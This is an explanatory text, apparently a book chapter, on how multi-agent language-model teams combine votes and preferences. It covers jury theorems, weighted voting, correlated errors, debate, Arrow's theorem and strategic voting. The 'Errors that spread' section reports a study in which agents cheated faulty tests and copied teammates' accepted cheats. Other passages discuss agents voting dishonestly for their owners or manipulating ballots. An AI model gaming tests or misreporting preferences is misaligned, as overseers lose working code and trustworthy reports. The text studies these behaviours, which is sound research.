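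The Shapley value is a poor tool for diagnosing a failed run. When the team scores zero, the credits must add up to zero, so they are little help in finding who made the mistake. Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose looking for the first harmful message instead. A judge checks whether the run was still on track halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the error, and so on, which takes about six checks for 64 messages. This search can miss an early error that another agent repaired. If message 10 contains a mistake, message 20 corrects it and message 50 ruins the run, the judge finds nothing wrong at message 32 and the search ends at 50, which is the right answer for most purposes.

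To decide whether to drop an agent, the shop can use leave-one-out credit, which measures how much the score would fall if that agent were removed and the rest kept. Suppose running the planner costs as much as 20 points are worth. Removing it would lower the score by 30, so it is worth keeping, even though its Shapley value is only 13.3. The shop should remove only one agent at a time and measure again after each removal, because two interchangeable testers would both have a leave-one-out credit of zero, and dropping both would leave the team without a tester.

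## Voting on questions that have a right answer

A patch either works or doesn't, so the shop can judge a voting rule by how often its result is right. A second tester is useless if it always reaches the same verdict as the first, but the shop can gain by asking both if they make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group can be right more often than any of its members. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

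Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time. Three agents are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven agents, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. The theorem also implies that adding agents makes the majority less accurate when each agent is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of eleven 24.7%.

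With more than two options, the right answer can win without half the votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that it only has to be each agent's most likely answer. If agents pick the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, a large enough group will almost always choose the right one. But if agents are most likely to pick a particular wrong answer, a larger group is more likely to choose it.

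### Weighted votes

Suppose a tester is right 90% of the time, two coders are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so following the tester alone would be more accurate.

To find the best weights, compare how likely a vote is if the patch works and if it doesn't. An agent with accuracy *p* votes yes with probability *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds that the patch works by *p*/(1 − *p*), and its no divides them by the same number. With independent voters the shop can multiply these factors together, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Each vote should therefore have the weight

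*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The tester's weight is ln 9 = 2.20 and each coder's is ln(7/3) = 0.85. The two coders' combined weight is only 1.69, so the tester always decides and the group is right 90% of the time. Three coders would have a combined weight of 2.54 and could overrule the tester if they all agreed, which would raise the group's accuracy to 91.0%. An agent that is right half the time has zero weight. An agent that is usually wrong has a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

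The sum should also include the chance, before the vote, that a patch works. Suppose only 22% of patches work, as with one model in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. If three coders who are each right 70% of the time vote two to one for a patch, it has a 40% chance of working. Even if the vote is unanimous, there is a 22% chance that the patch fails.

The shop can estimate the accuracies from past repairs, or use each agent's stated confidence as *p* if the agent is calibrated. The shop also needs honest votes. A firm whose coder wrote the patch may want its agent to vote yes regardless of what the agent believes, so the shop should leave that vote out. Agents with the same owner have less reason to vote dishonestly, but their errors may still not be independent, in which case the weights are wrong.

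### Shared errors

Suppose one repair in five contains a trap that misleads every agent, and the agents err independently on the rest. An agent that gets 87.5% of the other repairs right is right on 70% overall. A majority vote of three such agents is right 76.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if all their errors were independent. With eleven agents, the figures are 79.9% and 92.2%. Adding more agents can't raise accuracy above 80%, because they all get the trapped repairs wrong.

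Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states a limit on the accuracy of any rule that selects one of the models' answers, including weighted votes and routers. If all the models fail together on a fraction *β* of the questions, the accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *β*. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

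Before building a vote or router, a developer can use one set of graded answers to estimate the most it could gain over the best single model. On a hard set of exam questions, the best of 15 models scored 85.0% and all 15 failed on 3.0% of the questions, so no vote or router could have added more than 12 points. The achievable gain may be much smaller, since on an easier set, four routers captured at most 9% of the possible gain.

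Developers more often look at how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlate, but this does not determine how well a group will do. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. In one case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a different quarter. At least one agent is always right, so the limit is 100%, but the majority is right only 25% of the time. In another case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and each agent is wrong alone on a different quarter. The limit is then 75%, and the majority reaches it.

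*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent real models are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used the same formula as Bertalanič and Fortuna, but applied it to the models' errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. Even an unlimited number of such models would count as only 2.6.

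The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a standard statistical estimate of each voter's error rates, recovered at most 11% of the loss. However, part of the shared error may come from the answer key. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Where people split almost evenly, nine models that all choose the minority answer are counted as making nine errors.

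Other studies have found the same pattern on questions with firmer answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests (13% would be expected by chance) and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

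A shop with one clearly better model should therefore compare it with the vote before paying for a panel. If it uses a panel, it gains more from models that fail on different repairs than from additional models that fail on the same ones.

### Ranked ballots

So far we have used plurality voting, where each agent names one answer and the answer with the most votes wins. Agents could also rank all the options, which gives the voting rule more information.

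In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 multi-agent systems. They found that nearly all those with a group decision either let one agent decide, which was the most common arrangement, or used some form of plurality voting. They then built GEDI, a program that offers several voting rules for ranked ballots, and tested it on multiple-choice questions with ten copies of a model at a time. The eight models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old.

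The choice among the voting rules made little difference. For GPT-4 on the MMLU exam questions, the ballot of one randomly chosen copy was right 75.6% of the time, plurality reached 82.5%, and each of the five ranked rules reached 81.9%. Most differences between the rules were below one point, but Borda's rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, improved on plurality by 2.3 points for the smallest Llama model on a harder version of the test. Small differences are unsurprising when the voters are copies of one model and only the top answer counts. Ranked ballots were more useful for ruling out bad options.

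Zhao and colleagues also had an extra copy read all the ballots and decide alone. This did worse than plurality in 18 of 24 combinations of model and test. When the decider received random ballots instead of real ones, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 92.8% to 87.3% for GPT-4 and from 86.0% to 36.7% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

### Debate before the vote

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own before voting. Choi and colleagues compared this with a vote on the initial answers, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, the vote without debate averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

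To explain why debate doesn't help, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent answers at random in proportion to its weights, then adds 1 to the weight of each answer it sees, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief in the right answer is

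(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7

which equals the old one. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Individual debates can still go either way. If all five agents happen to be right, their belief rises to 80%, and if only two are right, it falls to 60%.

Debate can make the majority vote less accurate without making the average agent less accurate, because agents that have read the same answers tend to be right or wrong together. In this example, the majority is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% after one round. If the starting weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so that agents are more easily swayed, the majority's accuracy after the round drops to 78.0%.

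The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. This holds when identical agents all see each other's answers, but it can fail when each agent sees only its neighbours. More importantly, the model counts answers and ignores the arguments for them. Debate is supposed to help because a sound argument persuades more agents than a bad one, and the model excludes this effect by assumption. The theorem therefore shows that debate works only if correct answers have some advantage of this kind, but it doesn't show whether they do when language models debate.

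Choi and colleagues describe accuracy across rounds as essentially flat. For Qwen, this is true of only some benchmarks. Professional medicine and formal logic are parts of MMLU, and the task in HH-RLHF is to identify which of two replies people preferred.

| Benchmark | One agent alone | Average agent, round 1 | Average agent, round 5 | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% | 99.0% |
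| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% | 48.7% |

Choi and colleagues number the initial answers as round 0, so the first two columns suggest that the largest loss in arithmetic came when the agents first read each other's work. This drop would be a clear departure from a martingale, under which debate would leave expected accuracy unchanged. Arithmetic also accounts for Qwen's entire average loss from debate. Without arithmetic, Qwen's best debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points.

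In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, debate and voting mostly differed by less than a point. Voting also takes less compute, because each agent answers only once. Debate improved when agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer, but with Qwen it still averaged slightly less than the plain vote (76.3%).

### Voting or consensus

A group can also keep talking until enough of its members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules on six datasets, using three Llama 3 8B agents, each assigned a different expertise. Under the three consensus rules, the discussion ended once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then, depending on the rule, cast a single vote, ranked the answers, divided points among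 them, or approved as many as they liked.

Voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on average on the three reasoning datasets, and consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on the three knowledge datasets. The next table shows the averages for each type of rule, excluding approval voting, and results for the larger Llama 3 70B. The last column shows results for one 70B agent that reasons step by step.

| Dataset | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus | 70B: one agent |
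|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Two-thirds of voting's advantage on reasoning comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, and most of the rest from SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension. On StrategyQA, voting and consensus are practically equal. Kaesberg and colleagues trace the MuSR result to the small model's failure to follow the prompt when it worked alone or sought consensus, and the gap disappears with the larger model. The SQuAD gap remains, but this dataset includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and consensus did better on those.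 The evidence that reasoning tasks generally call for a vote is therefore weak. A single 70B agent also did better than both voting and consensus groups on four of the six datasets.

The comparison doesn't isolate the decision rule either, because the voting groups talked for 3.4 rounds on average and the consensus groups for 1.4.

Approval voting failed because the agents tended to approve every answer. This produced ties, and 59% of the discussions on MMLU ended without a decision. Rules that force each agent to choose between answers work better for agents that tend to agree.

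When each agent wrote its own answer before seeing the others', accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. The gain was 7.4 points when agents then saw only one another's latest solutions and did not converse. Adding agents also tended to improve accuracy, but longer discussions before the vote mostly lowered it.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 264 yes-or-no questions about Japanese law from three years of a competition, and found that the better rule depended on the model.

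| Model | Consensus | Voting | Best method without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models can correct each other in discussion, while smaller ones give in to the first answer they see. This is plausible, but it rests on four models and differences of 6 to 11 questions. The 30B model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so size alone is a doubtful explanation. For two of the four models, a vote among three separate answers by one agent, with no discussion, beat both kinds of debate. As in the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues, more agents raised accuracy slightly and more rounds lowered it.

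### Errors that spread

Agents can influence each other without debating. Many teams keep a shared record of finished work, and an agent that reads it before voting no longer votes independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strong this influence can be. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that cheated, and the instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

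When agents on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of the difference in the networks could be because cheating was easier on some problems, but in other experiments Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

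A majority vote magnifies a change in how often agents cheat. Suppose three agents vote on whether to use the cheat, each supporting it as often as the agents in the experiment cheated. If they work separately, a majority supports the cheat 1.4% of the time. If all three have seen an accepted cheat, a majority supports it 99% of the time. The models are the same in both cases, so a developer who tests agents one by one would give them the wrong weights for a team vote.

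Rejecting the bad answer only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a way to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

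Agents can also share errors through their instructions. Telling agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat when they worked alone.

These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But a shop can easily protect any team by collecting the votes before the agents see each other's work.

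### Declining to decide

If agents have already influenced each other, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models discuss ten-option exam questions. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

A system called conformal social choice can pass a question to a person. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them. To decide which options to keep, it uses past questions with known answers. If there are 99 of these, the system computes 1 minus the average probability the models gave the right answer on each, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the 95th score is 0.8, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least 0.2 on a new question. When one option remains,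 the system acts on it. When several remain, a person chooses among them, and when none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score is therefore among the lowest 95 at least 95% of the time, and the right answer is then among the options kept. This holds even if the models' probabilities are poor, although the system then keeps more options.

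In the final round, the system kept several options in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the models unanimously chose a wrong answer, and in 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where they unanimously chose the right one. People would therefore have to review about 1,575 answers to catch 480 errors. About 96% of the remaining unanimous answers were right, compared with 85% of all unanimous answers.

The results varied greatly by subject. In law, the system kept several options for nearly all the unanimous answers, right or wrong. In mathematics, it caught only 11.4% of the unanimous errors. A much simpler rule, which sends a question to review if its top option has an average probability below 0.95, caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors overall and flagged fewer right answers (26.8%).

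The main advantages of the conformal method are its guarantee and its short list of options. The list is useless for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch works, because keeping both options only shows that the system is unsure. The guarantee covers all questions together, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the answers the system acts on are right. It also applies only if the shop fixes the number of debate rounds beforehand. A system that acts as soon as one option remains would save the most computing, but it loses the guarantee.

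## Combining preferences that conflict

When agents represent people who want different things, the shop can't judge a voting rule by how often it finds the right answer. Suppose the shop's support, finance and development departments each have an agent, and the three agents must decide whether to patch the checkout, rewrite it or buy a payment service from another company. The agents agree on the facts but rank the options differently.

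| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Patch | Buy | Rewrite |
| Finance | Buy | Rewrite | Patch |
| Development | Rewrite | Patch | Buy |

Two of the three agents prefer patching to buying, two prefer buying to rewriting, and two prefer rewriting to patching. This is a majority cycle, so whichever option the shop chooses, two agents prefer the same alternative.

If the planner holds the votes in pairs, the option that enters last wins. When the first vote is between patching and buying, patching wins but then loses to rewriting. Buying wins if the first vote is between rewriting and patching. A planner that sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome, even if it doesn't vote.

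### Three rules and three winners

Reasonable rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose seven agents vote and waiting is a fourth option.

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rewrite | Buy | Wait | Patch |
| 1 | Rewrite | Patch | Buy | Wait |
| 2 | Patch | Buy | Wait | Rewrite |
| 1 | Buy | Patch | Wait | Rewrite |
| 1 | Wait | Patch | Buy | Rewrite |

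Under plurality, rewriting wins with three first places, although four agents rank it last. Borda's rule gives an option 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for its place on each ballot. Under this rule, buying wins with 13 points, ahead of patching with 12, rewriting with 9 and waiting with 8. Patching beats each of the other options by 4 to 3 in pairwise votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

Each result is correct under its own rule. Plurality counts only first choices, Borda's rule counts how far apart two options are on each ballot, and pairwise voting counts only which of the two is ranked higher. To choose among the rules, the shop needs a standard that a good rule should meet.

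### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking could meet a few modest standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group.
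- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no rule meets all four conditions. The group ranking may contain ties but no cycles.

Borda's rule violates independence. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. When green is added, the first three rank it last and the other two rank it between red and blue. Red now wins with 7 points to blue's 6, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

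The proof of the theorem also relies on the majority cycle. A group of agents is decisive if any preference all its members share becomes the collective preference. Suppose the support and finance agents are decisive together, and all three agents vote as in the first table.

1. Support and finance both prefer buying to rewriting, so the group ranking puts buying above rewriting.
2. If it also puts patching above rewriting, support has got its way against both other agents.
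3. If it doesn't, rewriting is at least level with patching. Buying is above rewriting and therefore above patching, so finance has got its way against both other agents.

Either way, one agent has overruled the other two on some pair of options. By independence, that agent prevails whenever each agent ranks that pair as it did here, wherever they place the third option.

Support's power over one pair extends to every other pair. Suppose support can force patching above rewriting in the group ranking. Suppose also that support ranks patching first, rewriting second and buying third, while the other two agents both rank rewriting first. The group then ranks patching above rewriting because support does, and rewriting above buying because all three agents do. It must therefore rank patching above buying, however the other two agents order those options. Repeating the argument covers the remaining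 pairs.

Weak Pareto makes the whole team decisive. Any decisive group with more than one member can be split in the same way, and one of the parts will be decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive agent, who is a dictator.

Groups can still make decisions that aren't arbitrary, despite the theorem. With two options, majority rule meets all four conditions. With more, Borda's rule meets every condition except independence, which a shop may decide it doesn't need. The shop needs only a winner, not a full ranking, but a related theorem applies to choosing a winner.

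### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a voting rule either has a dictator or is manipulable if it accepts any rankings, picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win. A rule is manipulable if, for some set of true rankings, a voter can get a winner it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

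Borda's rule is easy to manipulate. In the seven-agent vote, one of the two agents that favour patching can rank buying last instead of second. Buying then falls from 13 points to 11, and patching wins with 12.

The proof starts from what a truthful rule would have to do. Suppose patching wins, and one agent then changes its ballot but keeps below patching everything that was already there. Patching must still win. If buying won instead, there would be two cases:

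- The new ballot ranks buying below patching. An agent that truly had this ranking would gain by submitting the old ballot.
- The new ballot ranks buying above patching. The old ballot must have done so too, and an agent that truly had the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one.

A truthful rule provides a way to compare any two options by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which wins. The resulting group ranking meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, so the rule must have a dictator.

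The theorem guarantees only that an opportunity to manipulate exists in some situation. It does not establish how often such opportunities arise, how hard they are to spot or how much harm they do. It also does not cover rules with payments, such as truthful auctions, which set payments so that honest bidding is in each bidder's interest.

### Ways around the theorems

Pairwise votes don't produce cycles when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent likes an option less the further it is from the agent's ideal in either direction. Suppose the three departments have to decide how long to delay a release, and their ideal delays are 1, 3 and 14 days. If their preferences are single-peaked, the median ideal, 3 days, beats every other delay in a pairwise vote.

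The median rule is also truthful. The agent that wants 14 days gains nothing by asking for 38, and it could move the median only by asking for less than 3, which would give it a worse result. If the shop took the average instead, asking for 38 would raise the delay from 6 days to exactly 14.

However, the rule works only for some decisions. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in a majority cycle are not single-peaked for any arrangement of the options on a line. With three options on a line, no agent with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but in a cycle every option is some agent's last choice. Cycles also usually return when options differ in two respects, such as delay and cost.

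Numerical ratings provide information that rankings leave out. If each agent rates the options from 0 to 10 and the shop adds up the ratings, the order of two options depends only on the ratings of those two. But the shop has to assume that a 7 from the support agent means the same as a 7 from the finance agent. Agents also have a reason to exaggerate, for example by giving their favourite a 10 and everything else a 0. No choice of scale solves this problem, because a more general theorem by Gibbard covers ballots of any form.

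The shop could also use random dictatorship, which means drawing one agent at random and following its first choice. An agent's ballot matters only if that agent is drawn, so the agent has no reason to lie. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with three or more options, this is the only truthful rule that treats all voters alike and respects a unanimous first choice. The drawback is that a compromise wins only if the drawn agent ranks it first. In the seven-agent vote, rewriting would win with a probability of 3/7, even though four agents rank it last.

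A maximal lottery uses chance only when it has to. Let *m*ₓᵧ be the number of voters who prefer option *x* to option *y*, minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery that picks each option *x* with probability *p*ₓ is maximal if, for every option *y*,

Σ *p*ₓ*m*ₓᵧ ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all *x*. No option can then expect to beat the lottery in a pairwise vote. In the three-agent cycle, each option gets a probability of 1/3. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1, so patching wins the seven-agent vote for certain. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies the rule to rankings of AI agents, standard methods can compute the probabilities quickly.

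*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives a strong argument for maximal lotteries, based on two requirements. If two groups of voters separately arrive at the same lottery, the combined group should too. Adding near-copies of an option should not change the other options' chances, and the copies should divide their combined chance as they would if they were the only options. No deterministic rule meets both requirements, and maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule that does. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the proof from proportions of voters to any finite number of voters. The second requirement is useful for agents because copies of a model may well propose nearly identical plans.

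However, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under maximal lotteries. When majority preferences form a cycle, the winner is drawn at random, so the same ballots can produce different decisions on different days. A department that loses such a draw may find this hard to accept.

### Choosing several items

If the group can choose several items, it can give something to everyone. Suppose ten agents have $100 to spend on improvements that cost $20 each. Six agents approve only of improvements for customers, and four approve only of improvements to the code. But if the group funds the most popular items first, it will spend all $100 on improvements for customers, and the other four agents will get nothing they approve of.

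The method of equal shares instead gives each agent $10, which it can spend only on items it approves of. The six agents have $60 between them and buy three items, and the four have $40 and buy two. Total support is lower, because the last two items have four supporters each instead of six.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested such rules with language models that voted in place of real people. The models received descriptions of voters in American elections and in a Swiss city's vote on local projects. They matched individual choices well in the two-way American elections (84.5%) but rarely in the actual Swiss vote (5.7%), which had many options. The collective results were much closer. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the match between AI and human outcomes averaged 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than when the most popular projects won.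 This was partly because equal shares funds more and cheaper projects, but its match was still 22.8% higher when the number of winners was the same.

This study tested old models, but it points to a problem that no voting rule can solve, which is that an agent's ranking can depend on the layout of the ballot. When the ballot format changed, people's choices stayed 97.1% consistent, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini. Both theorems assume that each voter has one true ranking. An agent whose ranking changes with the layout may misrepresent its department without intending to.

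Strategic voting is also possible in elections with several winners. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, examined six rules for such elections and found that under each one, a voter can sometimes gain by not ranking its favourite first. Variants of the single transferable vote, which passes ballots on to voters' next choices, were relatively resistant to strategic voting. For two of the rules, the treatment of unranked options determined whether voters could gain by ranking a rival lower or by leaving options off the ballot. Developers should therefore decide in advance how to count an agent's incomplete ballot.

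### When manipulation is hard to compute

A rule might be safe in practice if nobody could work out how to manipulate it. For some rules, finding a profitable false ballot is NP-hard, as is choosing the winners of a combinatorial auction. One such rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice.

This protection depends on having many options. An agent that knows the other ballots can try every ranking, and there are only 120 rankings of five options and 3.6 million of ten. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, but a shortcut may still work in typical cases, because NP-hardness concerns the worst ones. Small groups are especially exposed because they often choose among few options, a single ballot is more likely to change the result, and there are fewer other ballots to guess. Nokia's *Designing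 fair elections for intelligent agents* adds that software agents may have far more computing capacity for such strategies than people do.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. In two of the three models of voters' preferences, large enough networks learned to profit from strategic voting under all eight voting rules, even when they knew only which option would beat the other in each pair. The eight rules include Nanson's, which is NP-hard to manipulate.

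The networks' gains from manipulation varied widely between voting rules, and Borda's rule was highly manipulable. The networks gained little under instant-runoff voting, although a voter with full information could gain a lot. Minimax and Split Cycle, which always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, were the least manipulable overall. With six options, knowing how many voters ranked each option first helped the networks little, except under plurality. Keeping ballots secret until voting closes is therefore an easy protection against manipulation, and probably a better one than a complicated rule.

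### Language models as strategic voters

Whether language models find such manipulations is still unknown. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark to test this, but they have published only its design and reference values, with no results for any language model.

Each of the 600 test elections has five voters and three to five options. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. A program called an oracle tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would produce a winner the model is assigned to prefer over the one an honest ballot would produce. Suppose three agents vote by plurality, with ties going to patching. One votes to patch, one votes to buy, and the third prefers rewriting to buying and buying to patching. If the third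 agent votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie and patching wins. It does better by voting to buy, because buying then wins.

By design, exactly half the elections have a profitable false ballot. The table shows how often a random ballot would succeed in those elections, and how many places higher on the voter's list the winner would be with the best ballot. Copeland's rule gives options points for winning pairwise votes.

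| Rule | Random ballot succeeds | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 places |
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 places |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 1.25 places |
| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 places |
| Borda | 12.8% | 1.32 places |

Borda's rule looks safest here and instant runoff looks weakest, the opposite of what Holliday and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Few false ballots succeed under Borda's rule and many succeed under instant runoff. But the ones that succeed under Borda's rule follow a simple pattern that a network can learn, while a voter without full information can't easily tell which ones will succeed under instant runoff.

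A random ballot succeeds 22% of the time, so a language model would have to do better than that to show any skill. It would also have to vote honestly when lying gains nothing, whereas a random ballot is false in 93% of those elections. The planned test covers four models and four prompts, including one that asks for an honest vote and one that asks for the best possible winner.

Experiments on matching provide some indirect evidence. Matching is a form of allocation, such as assigning school places to students, but participants also submit rankings. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models ranked their options honestly much more often than people did in comparable experiments. But the models were not always more honest under a rule where misreporting could not help them than under one where it could.

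Models also submit false rankings when they have nothing to gain. Zhu and colleagues tested four older models on a matching rule under which students cannot gain by lying, and the models put 4.2% of the pairs in their rankings in the wrong order. Adding a sentence that explained why honesty was safe cut this to 0.2%, while prompting the models to think through the later rounds made the rankings worse. A false ballot is therefore weak evidence that a model is voting strategically. A shop that wants honest votes should use a rule that makes honesty safe and explain to its agents why it does.

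### Who chooses the rule

An orchestrator that reads conflicting wishes and picks a plan has combined preferences, even if nobody named a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested three recent models in this position. In each problem, two users had rated five options. One possible rule is to pick the option with the highest total rating, and another is to pick the option whose lowest rating is highest. In one case, option C had ratings of 1 and 9 and option D was rated 4 by both users, so the first rule gave C and the second gave D.

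When Du named the rule, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. In the main experiment, Du used 600 conflicts with made-up ratings and 600 with real film ratings. The table shows how often the models chose the option with the highest total when the prompt didn't mention who should choose the rule ("open") and when it left the choice to the model ("delegated"). Otherwise, they nearly always chose the option with the highest minimum.

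| Model | Made-up ratings: open | Made-up ratings: delegated | Film ratings: open | Film ratings: delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

No model followed a stable policy. Rerunning an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. A department could therefore win or lose depending on which model the orchestrator uses or which run is counted.

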